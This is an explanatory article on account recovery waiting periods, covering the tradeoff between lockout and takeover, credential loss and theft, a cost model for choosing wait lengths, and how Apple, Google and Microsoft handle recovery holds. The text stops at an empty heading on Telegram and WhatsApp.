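# Account recovery waiting periods and the tradeoff between lockout and takeover

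## What account recovery is and the two ways it can fail

Account recovery is any process that restores access to an online account for someone who cannot sign in the normal way. Email services, banks, social networks and cryptocurrency wallets all need it because people forget passwords, break phones and give up old phone numbers. The most familiar kind is the link a website emails to someone who clicks "forgot password". Recovery is harder when a person has also lost whatever the provider would use to check who they are. In those cases, Apple, Google and some other providers impose a waiting period of hours to weeks before granting access.

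Suppose a woman loses her phone. She had changed her number a few months earlier and never told her email provider. When she tries to sign in from a borrowed laptop, the provider sends a code to the old number, and she can't update the number without signing in. She explains this to the provider and says the account is hers. A thief who bought her password after a data breach could tell the same story, also from an unfamiliar laptop, so the provider can't identify the owner from the story alone.

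In a post on Mozilla's support forum, *locked out of Gmail accounts*, a user describes spilling water on a computer while changing phone providers. Google wanted to send a code to the old number, which the user could not update without getting into the account. According to the advice site Ask Leo!, owners in this position have no way to prove their identity. Google suggests trying from a device, browser and place they have often used before, and guessing at questions rather than skipping them. Some still get a message that Google could not verify that the account is theirs, though they may try again.

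The claimant is the person asking for the account, who may be the owner or an impostor. The term also appears in *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard for access to government systems. A credential is anything a person uses to prove identity, such as a password, a phone that receives codes, a printed backup code or a passkey (a cryptographic key that replaces a password).

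A provider can misjudge a recovery claim in two ways. In a takeover, an impostor gains control of the account. In a lockout, the owner can't get back in, either temporarily or permanently. One bad decision can cause both, since an impostor who gets in will often change the password. Some attackers want only the lockout. Al Maqbali and Mitchell (2018), in *Web password recovery*, point out that merely triggering a false password change is enough to deny the owner service. *Lost and Found* (2025), a talk at the Black Hat security conference, likewise includes an attacker who knows the owner's recovery method but has no access to it, and who aims to spam the owner or lock them out.

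### Lost, leaked and stolen credentials

*On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design* (Eyal, 2021) examines how credentials fail in cryptocurrency, where customers have no bank to help them. It sorts keys into four states according to who can use them. The same categories apply to passwords and phones.

| State of the credential | Owner has it | Attacker has it | Can a check on it alone identify the owner? |
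|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lost | No | No | No: neither can present it |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes | No: both can present it |
| Stolen | No | Yes | No: only the attacker can present it |

A credential is lost when its owner forgets a password or throws out the hard drive that held a key. A password is leaked when someone else guesses it or records the owner's keystrokes, and the owner may not notice. A written code is stolen when a thief takes the only copy. Theft is the worst of these cases for a provider, because the check works as designed but accepts the thief instead of the owner.

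The provider also cannot tell which row of the table applies. The owner makes the same report whether the phone is at the bottom of a river or in a thief's pocket. NIST therefore tells providers to assume, in general, that a lost credential has been stolen or compromised, and to treat even a damaged one as compromised in case someone can still extract its secret. That rule is sound for deciding whether to cancel the old phone, but it does not help the provider decide who should get the account.

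Bruce Schneier's *A Taxonomy of Access Control* extended the four states from keys to whole accounts. An email account is leaked when an intruder quietly reads the mail while the owner keeps using it, and stolen once the intruder changes the password and locks the owner out. Eyal counts a wallet as failed in either case. If both parties can move the money, each can keep raising the fee it offers to get its own transaction through, and the attacker may be willing to spend nearly the whole balance to win. The owner of a leaked email account is somewhat better off, because they may be able to change the password before the intruder does.

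### Recovery as a second way in

Account recovery has to work for people who can't use their normal credentials, so the provider must accept some other proof of identity. Anyone who can supply that proof can get in, whether or not they own the account. An account is therefore no safer than its easiest recovery route, however strong its normal login is.

Saxe (2021), in *Account Recovery (v3)*, concludes that recovery must be at least as secure as ordinary sign-in, and gives a family example of weaker recovery. Saxe needed tax forms from an online share portal once a year and could never remember the password. The portal's recovery page asked for a mother-in-law's maiden name and a wife's date of birth, which Saxe entered each year to get the forms. The site never required a new password or notified the account holder that someone had gained access. The password therefore gave practically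 no protection, and anyone who knew the family could have traded the shares.

Weak routes also hide inside arrangements that look strong. Wang, Arora and Reiter, in *The 2FA Illusion*, tested 50 major websites between August and October 2024 and wrote each site's rules as logic. Take a site with two-factor authentication, meaning that it asks for two different credentials at sign-in. Let X stand for access to the account, P for the password and S for a code sent by text message. The sign-in rule is

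X ⇐ P ∧ S

so the password and the code together give access. Now suppose that the site also lets people reset a forgotten password with a text code:

P ⇐ S

If a site lets users reset their password with a text message, anyone who can read those messages can get both the password and the sign-in code. The user goes through two steps at every sign-in, but an attacker needs only the text messages. Of the 33 sites that offered two-factor authentication, 12 (36.4%) could be accessed this way with only a text code, an email message or an authenticator app.

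Email is the most common route. Among the 49 sites that allowed sign-in with a single credential, Wang and colleagues found only 8 where access to the owner's email was enough to sign in directly, but 44 (89.8%) once they counted password resets. *Email as a Master Key*, an older and larger survey by Li, Wang and Sun, reported similar results. Of the 239 busy websites it studied, 92.5% relied on email to reset passwords, and at 81.1% an attacker could take over an account with access to the registered mailbox alone. At the other sites that used email resets, the attacker would not know the username, or the site would block an unusual sign-in even with the right password. Wang and colleagues did not study hidden sign-in checks like these, so 89.8% may overstate the share of sites where a stranger on an unfamiliar machine could get in with a stolen mailbox. Turning on two-factor authentication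 helps, though it does not always work. With it on, email alone opened accounts at only 6 of the 33 sites that offered it.

Both kinds of error therefore matter more for an email account than for almost any other. An impostor who takes it over can reset many of the owner's other accounts. An owner who loses it loses the usual way back into those accounts, and Singh (2026), in *How to avoid getting locked out of your Google account*, warns that the damage can spread to every service connected to the address. Other accounts can be recovered through the mailbox, but the mailbox needs a recovery route of its own. Li and colleagues found that email providers relied on mobile phones much more than other sites did, and suspected that they would rather not send customers to a competitor's mailbox. Recovery by phone would not help the woman on the train, who has lost both her phone and her number.

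### Why a stricter test is not enough

A provider that doubts a claim can ask for more proof. But suppose the evidence is fixed: the device, the location, a few answers, and whatever credentials the claimant still has. The provider grants the claim if this evidence meets some threshold. If it raises the threshold, some claims that would have succeeded may now fail, and no new ones succeed. This can prevent takeovers, but it can also lock out more owners. Lowering the threshold does the reverse. A provider that has been weighing its evidence badly can reduce both takeovers and lockouts by weighing it better, but only until it is making the best use of what it has. Eyal gives the example of adding a PIN to a device that holds a key, which makes a thief less likely to be able to use the key but also makes the owner more likely to lose access to it.

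Eyal's model can be used to quantify the tradeoff. In this example, which uses invented rates and ignores theft, each credential has a 5% chance of being lost and a 5% chance of having leaked, independently of the others.

| Rule for granting access | Owner cannot pass | Impostor can pass |
|---|---|---|
| One credential | 5% | 5% |
| Either of two credentials | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Both of two credentials | 9.75% | 0.25% |
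| Any two of three credentials | about 0.7% | about 0.7% |

With two credentials, requiring both instead of either one replaces nearly all the takeovers with lockouts, but the total chance of failure stays at 10%, no better than with a single credential. With three credentials, requiring any two cuts the chance of each error to about a seventh of what it is with one credential. Eyal found this two-of-three rule to be the best available for three keys in a range of realistic settings.

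Real credentials are rarely so independent. An owner who loses a phone can lose its text messages, authenticator app and passkey at once, so three credentials on one phone protect against lockout about as well as one. Wang and colleagues found that the phone alone, without email, was enough to get into accounts at 23 of the 33 two-factor sites. Eyal also had no measured rates of loss and leakage to work from, and left those to future user studies.

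*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) proves that no procedure can avoid this tradeoff if the provider has no guarantee of hearing from anyone by a given time. Whatever procedure such a provider uses, some simple rule about which combinations of credentials are enough will do at least as well. Apart from rules that admit everyone or nobody, no rule is always at least as good as a different one. For example, one rule might require a password and another a password and a phone. If the owner has lost the phone and the attacker has neither credential, only the first rule lets the owner in and keeps the attacker out. If the owner has both and the attacker has learned the password, only the second does. Which rule is better depends on how often each situation occurs.

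Reducing both errors at once takes better evidence, though each piece can be fairly weak. Mouallem and Eyal calculated that adding a few easily forgotten passwords to a wallet's well-kept keys, in the right combination, cut its chance of failure by orders of magnitude. Saxe's bank reduces both errors by having customers bring a passport or driver's license to a branch, which most owners can do and few impostors will try. This gives customers less privacy because the bank has to know who they are, and many online services have never known their customers' identities.

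The other way is to allow time for evidence to arrive, since an owner who hears of a pending claim may object. *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication* (Maram, Kelkar and Eyal, 2024) studies this kind of exchange between claim and objection. Users wouldn't tolerate such a delay at every sign-in, but recovery is rare enough that they can, and NIST accepts that it may involve extended waits.

A provider has two goals in account recovery, which *SoK*, a review of key recovery by Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State (2026), calls safety and liveness. Safety means that no unauthorized party can use recovery to gain control, and liveness means that a legitimate claimant can complete it. Either is easy to achieve alone. Saxe's share portal had liveness and hardly any safety. Reddit, as Saxe describes it, favored safety. A user who had lost the password, the second-factor devices and the backup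 codes lost the account, with no appeal. This definition of liveness sets no deadline, so a provider that returns an account after three weeks has met it, even if the owner had no email during that time.

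## Why a wait can tell an owner from an impostor

A waiting period is the time between a recovery request and the moment the provider gives the claimant control of the account. During this time, the provider sends warnings to the phone numbers, email addresses and devices it has on file. An impostor can repeat anything the owner says, but an owner who still has access can respond to the warning and stop the recovery, for example by denying the request or signing in as usual. If nobody objects, the provider treats the silence as evidence that the claimant is the owner.

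The argument is clearest in cryptocurrency, because a blockchain has no staff who could check a passport. In *Reactive Key-Loss Protection in Blockchains*, Blackshear, Chalkias and colleagues propose a scheme in which anyone may claim any address (roughly, an account) without proving ownership. Whoever holds the address's secret key can cancel the claim by signing a transaction. A claim should therefore succeed only when the key is lost, and the owner is usually the first to know that. A stranger who claims addresses at random will mostly choose ones whose owners still have their keys.

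To make a claim in this scheme, the claimant first pays a fee and publishes a sealed claim, a string of characters computed from the address that does not reveal it. Within a set period, perhaps several hours to several days, the claimant must reveal the address and pay a second fee. Then the wait begins, which Blackshear and colleagues suggest should last months or even years. Both fees go into the claimed address. A rightful claimant gets them back with the rest of the money, but if a stranger's claim fails, the owner keeps them as compensation. The claim is sealed at first because other people can see a blockchain transaction before it is final and could otherwise file a rival claim ahead of an honest one.

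Orsini, Scafuro and Verber (2023), in *How to Recover a Cryptographic Secret From the Cloud*, apply the same idea to a secret backed up with a cloud company. A person who has lost every device and password posts a request and waits for a period chosen in advance, such as a week. Orsini and colleagues call an unchallenged request a "silent proof", which counts as evidence of ownership only because the owner could have denied the request.

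### How this differs from a rate limit or a cooling-off period

A rate limit caps how often someone may try to get in. For example, Blessing and colleagues report in *Web Authentication in the Age of End-to-End Encryption* that Apple allows 10 attempts at the passcode that protects a customer's backed-up passwords. Ten random guesses at a six-digit code have a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, and this protection works even if the owner never hears about the guesses. But a rate limit doesn't stop an impostor who already has what the provider asks for and needs only one attempt. The fees in Blackshear's scheme work similarly to a rate limit by making it expensive to claim thousands of addresses in the hope of finding one with a lost key.

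During an account recovery wait, whoever already has access to the account has the right to cancel the request, which may come from an impostor. The provider has to warn that person, because a two-week wait without a warning would mostly just delay impostors by two weeks. A cooling-off period for a contract has a different purpose, which is to give customers a few days to change their minds about something they are known to have signed.

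### What has to go right

Silence is good evidence only if several conditions hold, and each of them can fail. The warning must reach the owner, who must notice and understand it in time and be able to object. The impostor must be unable to block that objection and unable to object to a claim the owner makes.

A text warning to the woman who lost her phone after changing her number would go to whoever has the old number now. An email would reach her if she could still read her mail somewhere, but an intruder in the same mailbox could delete it before she saw it. Maram and colleagues recommend "sticky" messages for security notifications. Making the warning impossible to clear from the inbox during the wait would prevent an intruder from hiding it.

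No message will help an owner who has died or is in a coma. Blessing and colleagues point out that such owners would be vulnerable to any relative or acquaintance who knew the account name and was prepared to wait. The assumption that the owner is the first to know a phone is gone also fails for theft, because the thief knows sooner. For these reasons, Blessing and colleagues doubt that schemes like Orsini's would ever be feasible for the general public. Their criticism applies most strongly where the owner's failure to respond is the only evidence. Owners are less exposed if the provider also checks the claimant's device, location and remaining credentials, though a relative in the same house may pass those checks too.

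An owner who receives a warning may still not object. The most direct evidence comes from *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (Markert, Lassak and colleagues, 2024), which describes an experiment disguised as a psychological test of mental rotation. The 229 participants each created an account on the study's website. A week later, 119 of them received an email about a login they had not made, apparently from Chrome on a Windows computer in California. The email told them to change their password if they did not recognize the login. Only 26 of the 119 (22%) changed it over the next two days.

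About two-thirds of participants said they had read the email immediately, and most of the others had read it within a few hours, so slow reading was not the main problem. Of the 119, 25 could not remember the email afterwards, but 94 gave answers showing they understood that there had been a new login. Many people therefore understood at least part of the warning but did not act. Fifteen described a spontaneous decision to ignore it, 14 thought the email itself looked suspicious, 8 did not understand it, 6 were tired of such messages and 6 did not know how to react. Another 11 said the login was their own, although it was not. The invented details happened to match the real computer and location of 10 participants, as they sometimes would in an actual attack.

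These figures do not directly measure the share of owners who would stop a fraudulent recovery. The account was worth little, as 7 participants mentioned, and Markert and colleagues expect that more people would protect an account they valued. Pressing a button to deny a request is also easier than changing a password, and a long wait leaves time for reminders. But the participants had reason to watch their email, because invitations to the later, paid stages of the study would arrive there. The result is also close to earlier research reviewed by Blessing and colleagues, in which about a quarter of password warnings led to a password change. A provider that assumes nearly every owner will object is probably very wrong, but nobody has shown what the right figure is. Becerra Sanchez and colleagues found only three user studies among the 77 papers on key recovery they compared.

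In the other half of Markert's experiment, 110 participants received the same kind of email after signing in themselves, and none changed their password. If recovery warnings work the same way, owners will rarely stop their own claims by mistake.

Owners can also mistake an attacker's prompt for their own. Jubur, Saxena and Reegu (2025), in *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method*, describe an attack on phone prompts that ask the user to approve or deny a login. The attacker tries to sign in just after the owner does, so several prompts arrive together and the owner may approve the wrong one. A recovery warning with an approve button would carry the same risk.

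Markert and colleagues argue that people who get unnecessary warnings learn to ignore all of them, and more than 90% of their participants did not want a message about every login. An impostor could exploit this by filing repeated false claims until the owner stops reading the warnings. In Blackshear's scheme, the owner would earn money from each false claim, but an email provider that doesn't charge for recovery has to limit repeated claims in some other way.

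An owner who notices the warning still needs a way to object. One reason Blackshear and colleagues give for a long wait is that some cryptocurrency owners keep their key offline in a safe or need several people to sign. Orsini and colleagues add that people must start their own recovery as soon as they realize their credentials are gone, because until then they cannot stop anyone else's claim. Their scheme lets the owner hire a server to watch for claims, which helps when the owner is on vacation but cannot replace a missing key.

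The impostor may also interfere. On a blockchain, a powerful attacker might try to keep the owner's cancellation out of the public record until the deadline passes, though a longer wait makes this harder. Someone who knows that the owner has lost everything can also file a competing claim. In Blackshear's scheme, the claim with the earlier sealed version wins, which rewards speed. In Orsini's, two competing requests cancel each other, which keeps the secret safe from the impostor but also lets anyone who guesses the right moment block the owner's recovery.

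### Why a deadline matters

The previous section described Mouallem and Eyal's proof that, when messages may take any amount of time to arrive, no exchange with the parties does better than some fixed rule about credentials. This is because the provider can never learn anything from silence. Suppose it would give an impostor the account after 30 days without hearing from the owner. An objection that the owner sends on the first day may not arrive until the 31st. When the provider decides, it has seen exactly what it would have seen if the owner had sent nothing, so it gives the account to the impostor.

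Mouallem and Eyal define a procedure as successful in a given situation only if the owner wins whatever the attacker does and however late the messages are. Since the provider cannot rely on a reply, it may as well ask each person for everything in one message. The only useful content of that message is proof of which credentials the sender has, because anyone can make up the rest. The procedure therefore reduces to a fixed rule, such as "a password and a phone". Their proof concerns only security. Asking for a password first and texting a code only if the password is correct saves the provider money, even though it keeps out no more impostors than asking for both together.

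Maram and colleagues study the case in which messages arrive within a known time. Their example is a bank that emails a customer about a transfer and gives the customer a period to cancel it. Because the delivery time is known, the provider can wait until any reply must have arrived, then compare what the owner and the impostor have each shown.

An example with two credentials, a password and a phone, shows the advantage. The owner and the attacker may each have both, only the password, only the phone, or neither, which makes 16 situations. In 9 of them the attacker has everything the owner has, so comparing credentials cannot favor the owner. The table shows the other 7. In the last column, the provider waits for both people to respond and gives the account to whoever shows more credentials. If one shows only the password and the other only the phone, the provider gives the account to the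 one with the password.

| Owner has | Attacker has | Password required | Either is enough | Both required | Wait and compare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Neither | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Both | Password | Wrong | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Both | Phone | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Password | Neither | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
| Phone | Neither | Wrong | Correct | Wrong | Correct |
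| Password | Phone | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | Correct |
| Phone | Password | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

"Wrong" means the rule keeps the owner out, lets the attacker in, or both. No fixed rule is correct in more than 4 of the 7 situations, while waiting and comparing is correct in 6. No procedure could be correct in all 7, because the last two rows look identical to the provider, which sees only that one person has the password and another has the phone. Maram and colleagues proved a general limit of this kind for any number of credentials and found three types of procedure that reach it. In an earlier version, Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022) showed that no other procedure is as good with up to three credentials.

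A waiting period is an attempt to get the benefits of the second case under conditions closer to the first. If the provider waits longer than the owner could need to hear of the claim and reply, silence means that no owner is objecting. But if the owner is on a three-month expedition and the wait is two weeks, silence means very little, and the provider is back in the situation Mouallem and Eyal describe. No wait is long enough for everyone, so a provider has to assume that most owners will reply before the deadline.

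The theory also doesn't cover the hardest recoveries, in which the owner has lost every credential and the impostor has none. This is one of the 9 situations missing from the table. If both claim the account, their credentials don't distinguish them. Recovery can still work in practice because there is usually no impostor. Nobody else knows the account is vulnerable, so the owner's claim goes unchallenged during the wait.

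### How long to wait

Since owners differ in how quickly they notice a warning, the provider has to weigh the takeovers that another day would prevent against the harm that it would do to owners who are locked out. A simple model shows what this depends on. Let q be the share of recovery claims that are fraudulent and L the loss from a takeover. Let r be the share of owners whom the provider can reach and who are able to object. These owners notice the warning at a rate of k per day, so after T days a fraction 1 − e^(−kT) of them have noticed and objected. Finally, let c be the cost to a locked-out owner of each day of waiting. The expected cost per claim is

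C(T) = qL[1 − r(1 − e^(−kT))] + (1 − q)cT

The first part is the expected loss from takeovers, which falls as the wait gets longer. The second is the cost to genuine owners, which rises by the same amount every day. The best wait ends when one more day would cost as much as it saves. Setting the derivative of C(T) to zero gives

qLrk·e^(−kT) = (1 − q)c

and solving for T gives the best wait:

T = (1/k) ln[qLrk/((1 − q)c)]

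If this comes out negative, the best wait is none at all.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10% of claims are fraudulent (q = 0.1), a takeover costs $5,000, 80% of owners can object (r = 0.8), those owners take two days on average to notice (k = 0.5), and a locked-out owner loses $50 a day. The best wait is then about 3 days.

| Wait | Takeovers prevented | Takeover loss per claim | Lockout cost per claim | Total |
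|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| 1 day | 31% | $343 | $45 | $388 |
| 3 days | 62% | $189 | $135 | $324 |
| 7 days | 78% | $112 | $315 | $427 |
| 14 days | 80% | $100 | $630 | $730 |
| 30 days | 80% | $100 | $1,350 | $1,450 |

Nearly all the owners who will object do so within the first week. Extending the wait from 7 days to 30 therefore prevents hardly any more takeovers, but it adds more than $1,000 to the average cost of a claim. No wait, however long, protects the remaining 20% of owners (the share 1 − r), who have outdated contact details, ignore the warning, or have no way to answer it.

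With the same numbers, three days without an objection lowers the chance that a claim is fraudulent from 10% to about 4%, assuming that nobody objects to genuine claims. Even an unlimited wait without an objection would lower it only to about 2%, because some owners would never reply.

If being locked out costs only $10 a day, the best wait rises to about 6.2 days. That figure might fit an old photo account, while $50 a day is closer to an email address used for work. At $50 a day, if only 20% of owners can object, the best wait falls to about 0.2 days, or 5 hours, and saves only about 50 cents per claim compared with no wait. Below 18%, waiting is not worth it. Less responsive owners should get a shorter wait because a long one would cost genuine claimants just as much and catch fewer impostors.

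Markert's results suggest that owners who react may do so quickly, but that many never will. If 22% of owners would object and took about five hours on average (k = 5), the best wait would be about half a day and would prevent about 20% of takeovers. The provider would gain much more by getting other owners to respond than by extending the deadline. It could encourage more responses by keeping contact details up to date, sending the warning through several channels, or explaining more clearly what has happened. Only 21% of the 72 real login notifications that Markert and colleagues collected explained why the user was receiving them.

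The model leaves out several things that could justify a different wait. Impostors may give up when they see the wait, which makes q smaller, or they may file their claims while the owner is in the hospital, which makes r smaller. The cost of a lockout may also jump, for example on the day rent is due. And the dollar losses fall on different people, since a longer wait protects some owners from takeover by keeping others locked out longer.

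### When the hijacker is already signed in

Often the impostor is inside the account and receives the warnings instead of the owner, the reverse of the case considered so far. The four credential states in Eyal's model also apply to the power to object.

| Who can object | If the owner claims the account | If an impostor claims it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner (safe) | The claim succeeds | The owner can stop it |
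| Nobody (lost) | The claim succeeds | The claim succeeds |
| Both (leaked) | The impostor can stop it | The owner can stop it |
| Only the impostor (stolen) | The impostor can stop it | The claim succeeds |

If the owner and the impostor can both object, neither may ever get control. Blackshear and colleagues describe this problem in cryptocurrency vaults, which delay each payment so that the owner can cancel it with a second key. If a thief gets the second key too, the owner and the thief can each cancel every payment the other makes, and nobody can spend the money.

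The last row is worse for the owner. Suppose a thief has the woman's phone, unlocked. The phone is still a trusted device, meaning it is already signed in to the account and the provider accepts it as evidence of ownership. She borrows a laptop and starts a recovery. The provider sends a warning to the phone, and the thief denies the request. If the provider counts ordinary use of the account as an objection, the thief can stop the recovery just by using the account, without reading the warning. She can start again, but the thief can stop the new request too. Meanwhile, the thief can use her email and reset the passwords on her other accounts.

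A longer wait gives a thief who has the owner's phone more time to notice the warnings and block the owner's claim. If the thief notices warnings at the same invented rate as the owners in the example (k = 0.5), the owner's claim has a 22% chance of surviving a three-day wait and a 3% chance of surviving a week. A thief who is using the phone would probably notice within minutes.

When someone on an unfamiliar laptop claims an account and a familiar phone rejects the claim, the provider can't tell from this whether the owner is rejecting an impostor or an attacker with the phone is rejecting the owner. Mouallem and Eyal, citing Maram's work, note that even with a guaranteed reply time, no procedure succeeds unless the owner has at least one credential that the attacker lacks. Changing the length of the wait or the wording of the warning doesn't remove this requirement.

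She needs evidence that the thief does not have, and the provider has to give it more weight than the phone. A printed recovery code kept at home would do, if the provider ranked it above a trusted device. Maram and colleagues recommend ranking credentials in this way for access to bank accounts. Without a ranking, the thief's objection cancels her claim even though she has the better proof. But with this ranking, a burglar who finds the code could overrule an owner who is still signed in.

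The provider could also treat an objection as the start of a dispute instead of the end of the claim. It might ask both sides for more evidence, or freeze the account, which would block all activity on it without giving control to anyone new. A freeze would keep the thief from emptying the account while the provider investigates. But it would also let any stranger lock out an owner by filing a false claim, even if the owner correctly objected, so the provider would need some evidence before freezing anything.

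## How Apple, Google and other providers run the wait

Apple treats its waiting period as a last resort. As of December 2026, Apple's *If you forgot your password and can’t sign in* gives the example of someone who traded in an old iPhone, has no other trusted device and has already switched to a new phone number. Apple advises people who expect to get a device or number back soon to hold off on starting account recovery, because they will regain access faster.

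### Apple

An owner who is still signed in on an iPhone, iPad or Mac can usually change the password there. Otherwise, Apple may ask for a code sent to the phone number the owner registered as trusted, access to the account's email address, or the security code of the payment card on file. It may also ask for a code from a recovery contact, a person the owner chose in advance. Setting up a recovery key, a long code that only the owner holds, turns off Apple's standard recovery process.

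A claimant who can't provide enough of this evidence can request account recovery on Apple's website or in its Support app on a borrowed device. According to *Account Recovery thoroughly explained*, a guide by a member of Apple's support forum, the website shows the last two digits of the trusted phone number and asks for the whole number. The claimant doesn't need to have that phone but must remember the number to start a recovery.

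Apple's site then offers the quicker methods again. A claimant who declines them sees a warning about a longer wait and can then confirm any details they still have, such as the email address or the payment card. If they no longer have the old phone number, they give a new one and enter a code sent to it. Apple uses that number for the rest of the request. A claimant who can't confirm enough gets a message that the password can't be reset at this time.

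The woman could therefore start a recovery if she remembers her old number. Her friends, colleagues and former partners may remember it too, so knowing the number is weak evidence that someone owns the account, and much of the protection against takeover has to come from the wait.

Apple says that recovery could take "several days or more" and, on its page about trusted devices, that the time depends on what account information the claimant can provide. According to the forum guide, someone who confirms both a code sent to the trusted number and the main payment card will wait less than someone who confirms only an email code.

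In *Will Apple call or text my number for account recovery?* (2025), forum members quote Apple's description of what happens next. Apple says it will email the claimant within 72 hours with the date and time when they can expect to regain access. When the wait is over, Apple sends a text or makes an automated call with instructions. If neither arrives, the claimant can continue on Apple's recovery page once the date has passed. The claimant can also check the remaining time on the website, which helps people whose only address is an iCloud mailbox they can't open.

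Apple users report very different waits. In *Apple ID recovery shows 6-day timer and no SMS received* (2026), someone who had been through the process mentioned waits of 3, 6 and 27 days. The person asking had seen a timer change from about 24 hours to 6 days, and in *Apple increased the wait time from 24 hours to 13 days*, a user helping their father reported a similar increase. Another forum post, *How long is the wait time for Apple Account recovery?*, describes an evaluation of 24 to 72 hours, after which Apple sets the final wait. The first timer may therefore have counted down to the end of the evaluation. People whose recovery went smoothly have little reason to post on a help forum, so these reports don't show how long a typical wait is.

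Apple says that contacting the company won't speed up account recovery, and the message that announced the 13-day wait said the same.

#### What cancels an Apple request

Signing in with the correct password, or changing the password from a trusted device, cancels an Apple recovery request. Apple also cancels the request if it detects activity from a device signed in to the account. It therefore tells people who started the request on the web to turn off all their Apple devices for the whole wait. People who started on a device with recent software can keep using that device. An owner who finds an old iPad but has forgotten its passcode should turn it off too.

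Apple's advice has varied. In *No response to account recovery request by expected date*, a thread started by RunnerGirl13pnt1 (2025), another forum member quoted a version that told everyone to turn off all other signed-in devices, regardless of how they had started the recovery request. The same text, like one reported by AppleInsider, warned that if someone had filed a request on the web, using the device they filed it from might cancel it.

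Apple treats ordinary use of a device as an objection to a recovery request, so an owner who ignores the email about an impostor's request can still stop it by using their phone. This avoids much of the problem in Markert's experiment, where most people read a warning and did nothing. The protection fails if the owner's only device is broken or switched off, which is also when a genuine owner is most likely to need recovery.

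The same rule can block the owner's recovery even when no thief has the phone. If a tablet the owner gave to a relative years ago is still signed in, the relative can cancel the request just by using it. The owner may not realize what happened. One forum user, RunnerGirl13pnt1, expected to hear from Apple on November 12 and had heard nothing two days later. The forum member who replied suspected an automatic cancellation, but nobody in the thread confirmed it.

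After someone gets into an account, Apple may make a newly added device wait a short time before it can change critical account information. The owner's other trusted devices can make changes immediately, so an owner who still has one has a head start over an impostor on a new phone.

### Google

Google calls its waiting period a security hold and applies it when something about a recovery request is unusual. According to Google's *Why your account recovery request is delayed*, the company alerts the owner through the recovery phone and email address on file, and the owner can deny the request. Google also lets owners choose guardians, whom it calls recovery contacts, but *Add, manage & use recovery contacts* says that they do not receive security alerts. A guardian therefore won't hear about an impostor's claim unless the impostor asks for that guardian's help.

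The often-quoted delay of 6 hours to 30 days comes from Google's *Learn why your account recovery request is delayed*, a guide that was online in September 2025. By March 2026, Google's main help page said only "a few hours or a number of days". The older range may still apply, but a claimant can't count on 30 days being the maximum.

According to both versions, the length of the wait depends on risk and may be longer for an account with two-step verification, Google's name for two-factor authentication. Owners who took more care over security may therefore wait longer. Google does not explain why, but one possible reason is that these owners usually have several ways to prove who they are, so a claimant who can't use any of them looks more suspicious.

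A claimant who finds better evidence during the hold doesn't have to wait for it to end. Google suggests starting recovery again from a device where the owner normally signs in, which may make recovery faster or more likely to succeed. For example, someone locked out while traveling could try again from their old laptop after getting home.

According to Google's older guide, a successful sign-in during the delay also cancels the request. Many people stay signed in on their phones for months, and the guide does not count using a signed-in phone as an objection. If Google follows it literally, an owner who misses the alert and keeps using their phone without signing in again won't stop the claim, whereas using a signed-in iPhone would stop an Apple request.

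When the hold ends, Google still decides whether the claimant is the owner. If it accepts the claim, it emails a password reset link that expires after 7 days. A claimant can therefore wait the full period, face no objection, and still be refused. This protects owners who never saw the alert, but a genuine owner can also wait weeks and not recover the account.

### When old recovery details keep working

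An intruder will often change an account's password and replace the owner's recovery phone and email with their own. If the new recovery details took effect immediately, the owner could no longer receive recovery codes, and future warnings would go to the intruder.

Google's *Set up recovery options* says that Google may keep sending codes to an account's previous recovery details for 7 days after someone changes them. If an intruder replaces the owner's phone number on a Monday, the owner may be able to get a code at the old number until the following Monday and use it to take the account back. In the terms used earlier, this delay can keep a leaked account from becoming a stolen one for a week.

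New recovery details can also take time to become usable. A new recovery phone may take up to 7 days to take effect, and Google says it may be a week before a new number can verify sensitive actions such as changing the password. A new guardian can't help with recovery until 7 days after accepting the invitation, so an intruder can't add an accomplice and get that person's help right away. Owners with a trusted passkey or security key (a small device that proves identity at sign-in) may be able to get a new phone number accepted sooner, but an intruder who has only the password can't.

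Lister reports in *Gmail Hacked?* that Google confirmed the 7-day window to a Forbes journalist, and that owners see no countdown. The window is most useful to people who notice the intrusion quickly. Someone who returns from a two-week vacation to find that the recovery phone was changed on the first day has already missed it.

Google's delay in replacing a recovery number can also help a thief. If someone steals a user's phone while the number is still active on it, Google may keep sending codes to that phone for a week after the user changes the recovery number. The user would also need to have the phone company block the old number.

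When Google detects a suspicious sign-in method on an account, it disables the method at once and notifies the owner, who has 30 days to confirm having added it. If the owner doesn't respond, Google deletes the method. Missing this message means losing one way of signing in, whereas an owner who misses the message about a recovery claim could lose the account.

### Microsoft

Microsoft uses a longer delay for changes to security details. According to Microsoft's *What does "Scheduled for removal" mean?*, a sign-in method keeps working for 30 days after someone asks to remove it. During that time, anyone signed in to the account can see the removal date on the security page and cancel the removal.

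Microsoft advises an owner who didn't ask for the removal to cancel it, then remove any new methods they don't recognize. Taken literally, the second step would be subject to the same 30-day delay that protects the owner, so an intruder's own method would keep working during that time. A user describes a similar problem in *Account Recovery Is Broken. Locked Out After “Successful” Recovery*, a post on Microsoft's question forum. After filling out the recovery form twice a day for a week, the user got back in and tried to replace a compromised security email with a phone number, but Microsoft said the change would take 30 days.

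Removing every security detail from a Microsoft account at once restricts the account for 30 days, according to Microsoft's *What does “Security info change is still pending” mean?* During that time, Microsoft sends notifications to the original phone numbers and email addresses. The user can still read email, open most files and buy things from the Microsoft Store, but can't change the password or payment card. If two-factor authentication was on, the user also loses access to email and files. Canceling the change requires access to the old details, which stops an intruder who never had the owner's phone from canceling through it, but also forces an owner who replaced the details after losing that phone to wait.

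Microsoft uses a different process for people who can't sign in. They fill out a recovery form with details such as the exact subject lines of recent emails, old passwords and the hardware ID of an Xbox. Microsoft promises a result within 24 hours and lets people try again up to twice a day, without counting wrong answers against them. Owners get a quick answer, but the decision depends on what the claimant knows, and a relative or an intruder who has read the mailbox may know much of this information. The form can't help someone who turned on two-step verification and has lost every backup method. Support agents can't help either, because Microsoft forbids them to send reset links or change account details.

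### Telegram and WhatsApp

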